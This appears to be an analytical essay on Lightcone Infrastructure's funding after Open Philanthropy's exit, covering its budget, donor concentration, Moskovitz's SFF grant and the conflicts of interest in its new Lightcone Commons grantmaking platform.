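Public donations and SFF grants kept Lightcone going after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. Much of the lost money came back through SFF in 2026. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, probably gave Lightcone $3.0 million this way, more than Lightcone had said it needed for the whole year. Lightcone also started charging fees that year for helping Moskovitz, Tallinn and others give their money away.

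### How Open Philanthropy left

In September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Lightcone totaling $4.5 million over two years. In 2023, it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of that, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the remaining $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work, which presumably included Lighthaven.

Open Philanthropy's two awards total $7.46 million, more than the $6.6 million in ordinary grants that SFF recommended from Tallinn between 2021 and 2026. Lightcone also relied on very few funders in 2022 and 2023. FTX gave about $4 million in 2022, and SFF recommended $3.1 million from Tallinn across both years. The three funders together committed about $14.6 million, about half of it from Open Philanthropy.

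By late 2024, Lightcone could no longer count on its LessWrong funding being renewed either. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote in a public comment that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, had decided to leave "this broad space", so Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Rose was unsure what it would have decided, but thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety and that Lightcone was plausibly among the best options for donors who shared its goals.

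Habryka describes the exit more harshly. He believes Open Philanthropy has "some kind of blacklist" covering Lightcone, and that its staff rate Lightcone highly but cannot recommend grants because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. Rose also attributes the decision to the donors rather than the staff who evaluated Lightcone, but gives no reason for it. The reputational motive is Habryka's interpretation, and losing his largest funder may have biased him, though Rose, as an Open Philanthropy employee, also had reasons to be tactful.

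### Lightcone's budget after the exit

Lighthaven's rental income has not replaced any of this money, because the campus spends more than it earns. These are Lightcone's accounts for 2025:

| 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's spending, including $1 million in interest | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's revenue | $3.2 million |
| Lighthaven's shortfall | $0.4 million |
| Net cost of LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
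| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Donations needed | $3.1 million |

Lighthaven's revenue also depended heavily on one customer. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of that revenue, to book the campus for five months. It was about to move its summer programme to its own building. Habryka expected Lighthaven to earn more without MATS in the long run, since nearly every other customer pays more per day, but he did not expect to fill all of the vacated dates in 2026.

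Donors therefore had to pay for everything else. In late 2024 Lightcone appealed to the public for $3 million and raised just over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruism grantmaking programme, arrived in mid-2025 and saved Lightcone from borrowing to pay its deferred interest. Habryka did not expect the EA Infrastructure Fund to give again, because he thought its incoming leadership would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

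Lightcone appealed for money again in December 2025, with less than a month's spending in the bank. Without the deferred interest, it needed about $2 million to continue as before, and it hoped to raise $3 million. With $1.4 million, it could survive by mortgaging the property next door, which would cost around $70,000 a year in interest and some lost rental income. If it raised less than that and had no firm promises of more, Habryka expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content, but did not expect to run the forum himself on a much smaller budget.

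Lightcone counted SFF's match, worth at most $325,000 after Tallinn's withholding, towards its fundraising total. It evidently got enough money or firm promises to stay open, since it was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven when it launched a new platform in July 2026.

### Could LessWrong cost less?

Some critics think Lightcone should need much less money. Mikhail Samin, who advises against donating, argues that running LessWrong costs far less than Lightcone spends. Another critic noted that Lightcone paid six people $1.4 million, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their salaries. That would save $700,000 a year, around a third of what Lightcone needed from donors for 2026.

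Habryka says Lightcone aims to pay its staff about 70% of what they could earn in industry, but pay has drifted below that because Lightcone has not raised it for some time. He also points to work on the LessWrong forum that readers rarely see. New submissions more than tripled in 2025, many of them written by AI against the forum's rules, and Lightcone built moderation tools that cut processing time by about 40%. It also spent about eight staff months rebuilding LessWrong's code, which divided the team. Habryka estimated that advertising would bring in around $40,000 a year, when LessWrong was costing more than $1 million.

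The best evidence that LessWrong is worth its cost comes from a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers. Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then divided each organisation's costs by the result. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, against $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Only SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers, did better, at $9.

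Rose thinks the method broadly makes sense but sees two problems with relying on it. It captures harm poorly, because people got into the survey by doing work that Open Philanthropy already liked. It also measures the average value of past spending, while a donor needs to know what additional money would achieve. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so the forum might keep much of its value on a smaller budget. Rose guessed that the value of extra money falls perhaps three to ten times more steeply for Lightcone than for many other grantees, though he called the figure "very made-up".

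Samin is right that a donation to Lightcone pays for much more than a forum. The $1.7 million for projects other than Lighthaven also covered the design of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, and publicity for a book on AI risk. Lightcone charged about $100,000 for its work on *AI 2027*, which was less than the cost of the staff time. Some readers like this mixture, and others have asked Lightcone to split its projects so they can choose which to fund. Donors currently can't fund LessWrong alone.

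### How few donors?

In December 2025, Habryka wrote that Lightcone was "mostly funded by donations from private individuals", and the accounts for that year support this. The public appeal brought in about two-thirds of the $3.1 million that Lightcone used. Tallinn's ordinary grant through SFF, with half withheld, made up 11% of Lightcone's donations. The full $661,000 would have been 21%. Most of the match on the December appeal came too late to be included in these figures.

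Tallinn had therefore become a fairly small source of new money, although Lightcone still owed his company $20 million. SFF's conflict-of-interest rules are one reason its grants did not grow to fill the gap. Habryka is friends with many of the people SFF invites, and he estimates that about half of the Recommenders have had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application, so Lightcone cannot receive the money they direct.

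The "private individuals" who give to Lightcone may be few. Lightcone could raise $2 million from 100 gifts of $20,000, the level above which it offers to name a meeting room or gazebo after the donor. One donor, known as Drethelin, has a garden named in recognition of a $150,000 gift, an amount equal to nearly 5% of the donations used in 2025. Another promised $50,000. Lightcone's public appeals probably depend on a few dozen large donors, but that is a guess from the size of the known gifts.

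Losing one such donor would hurt Lightcone less than losing Open Philanthropy did. But this independence meant running an annual campaign in which Lightcone warned that it might close.

### Moskovitz's $3 million

Habryka wrote in December 2025 that SFF was the only large philanthropic funder able to support Lightcone's work, and that as far as he knew this would remain true through at least 2026. Within a year, SFF had recommended $3,682,000 for Lightcone. Moskovitz's part was probably $3,011,000, or 82%.

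This would cover 18 months at the $2 million a year Lightcone said it needed. It is slightly more than the $2.96 million Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023, which had to last two years. Tallinn's ordinary grant in the same round would bring Lightcone only $89,000 if he still withheld half. Under SFF's existing rules, Moskovitz's grant would not unlock Tallinn's $493,000 matching pledge, so Lightcone still has a reason to appeal to the public.

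Moskovitz's share of Lightcone's donations in 2026 depends on how much the winter appeal raised. If it raised between $1.4 million, the least Lightcone could survive on, and the $3 million Lightcone hoped for, and Lightcone receives Moskovitz's whole grant that year, he would account for about half to two-thirds of its donations. Habryka's phrase would still be accurate, since Moskovitz is a private individual, but Lightcone would depend on one person's money about as much as it did when Open Philanthropy funded it.

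Moskovitz does not appear to have explained the grant in public. The Recommenders' enthusiasm may account for some of it, since SFF's software uses their judgments to recommend grants. But Tallinn funded the same round and gave Lightcone far less, so Moskovitz probably either put more weight on the Recommenders who favoured Lightcone or raised the amount himself at the end. Either would be hard to reconcile with a lasting objection to having his name next to Lightcone's, because SFF publishes both. He may have changed his mind, or been more worried about what Open Philanthropy endorsed as an institution than about his own gifts. A single grant does not show that he will give again, or that Open Philanthropy will.

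### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone had already run Lightspeed Grants in 2023, mainly with Tallinn's money. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone and its funders chose about five evaluators to assess the applications. At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's recommendations in the $21.29 million total for its round that autumn. Habryka did not apply to Lightspeed for Lightcone's budget, because he worried about the incentives of building a system that funds its builders.

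Lightcone Commons is a larger and more permanent version of this idea, with a new round planned every three months. Funders and evaluators each rank the projects they would pay for, and funders can also hand part of their budget to evaluators they trust. When two funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose Tallinn brings $10 million and Moskovitz $5 million, and Tallinn would fund a project up to $90,000 and Moskovitz up to $120,000. Tallinn would pay $60,000 of the first $90,000 and Moskovitz would pay the other $30,000. Moskovitz would also pay the last $30,000 alone.

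The platform drops several of SFF's requirements. Applicants do not need a Speculation Grant, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. In return for running it, Lightcone charges 3% on top of the grants, in addition to the evaluators' 2%. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, listed these tentative commitments for the first round:

| Funder | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others give $10 million |
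| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3 million and $2 million |
| Long Term Future Fund | about $2 million |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | about $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | about $300,000 together |

The total is about $24.3 million, and Tallinn and Moskovitz account for 62% of it. Without Moskovitz, the listed commitments other than Tallinn's come to about $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million that Tallinn required. If Moskovitz withdrew and the anonymous donors gave only their minimum, the round could lose Tallinn's money as well.

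By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants for its first round, which Habryka had expected to distribute $15–25 million. A 3% fee on $20 million is $600,000, and four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the $2 million Lightcone needed from donors in 2026. Its income will probably be lower because it offers discounts to large funders, and some of the fee will go on staff and administration. But if the platform keeps its planned size, fees could become one of Lightcone's main sources of money. Previously, Lightcone had done similar work free of charge for the projects it sponsors, while other sponsors usually take 6–12%.

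A reader of Mowshowitz's article on the launch asked why an organisation that often seemed close to bankruptcy should coordinate other people's giving. The worry is reasonable, since funders would lose the platform if Lightcone closed between rounds. Regular fees would make closure less likely, but they would come largely from the two men who already fund Lightcone. If it quarrelled with either, it could now lose both a grant and a paying customer.

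The evaluators raise a further problem. Habryka selects them, unless a funder brings one, and he is an evaluator himself. Of the seven confirmed for the first round, six had some tie to Lightcone:

- Habryka runs it.
- Caleb Parikh manages the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which became a Lightcone programme in 2025. Parikh also heads the Long Term Future Fund, where Habryka is a fund manager.
- Elizabeth Van Nostrand received an SFF grant through Lightcone in 2022.
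- Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had all donated to Lightcone or strongly recommended it to others.

If Lightcone applied for money on its own platform, a recusal rule as strict as SFF's might exclude most of the panel. *Lightcone Commons* describes no such rule, and evaluators may recommend any organisation. The main safeguard is that funders can normally see every evaluator's ranking before they commit. They can also ignore an evaluator, bring their own or leave. A careful funder could therefore notice if evaluators were favouring Lightcone, but the busy funders the platform is for are less likely to. Habryka suggests that someone who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours.

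Lightcone's two largest backers may also run short of money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher.

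Habryka hopes that employees of AI companies will become a new source of donations. In December 2025 he gave Anthropic a 35% chance of going public in 2026, and thought that by the end of that year its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion annually. Anthropic has since gone public. If even a few of its employees fund Lightcone, Lightcone will depend less on Moskovitz and Tallinn, but a crash in AI shares would reduce the wealth of both the new donors and the existing ones.
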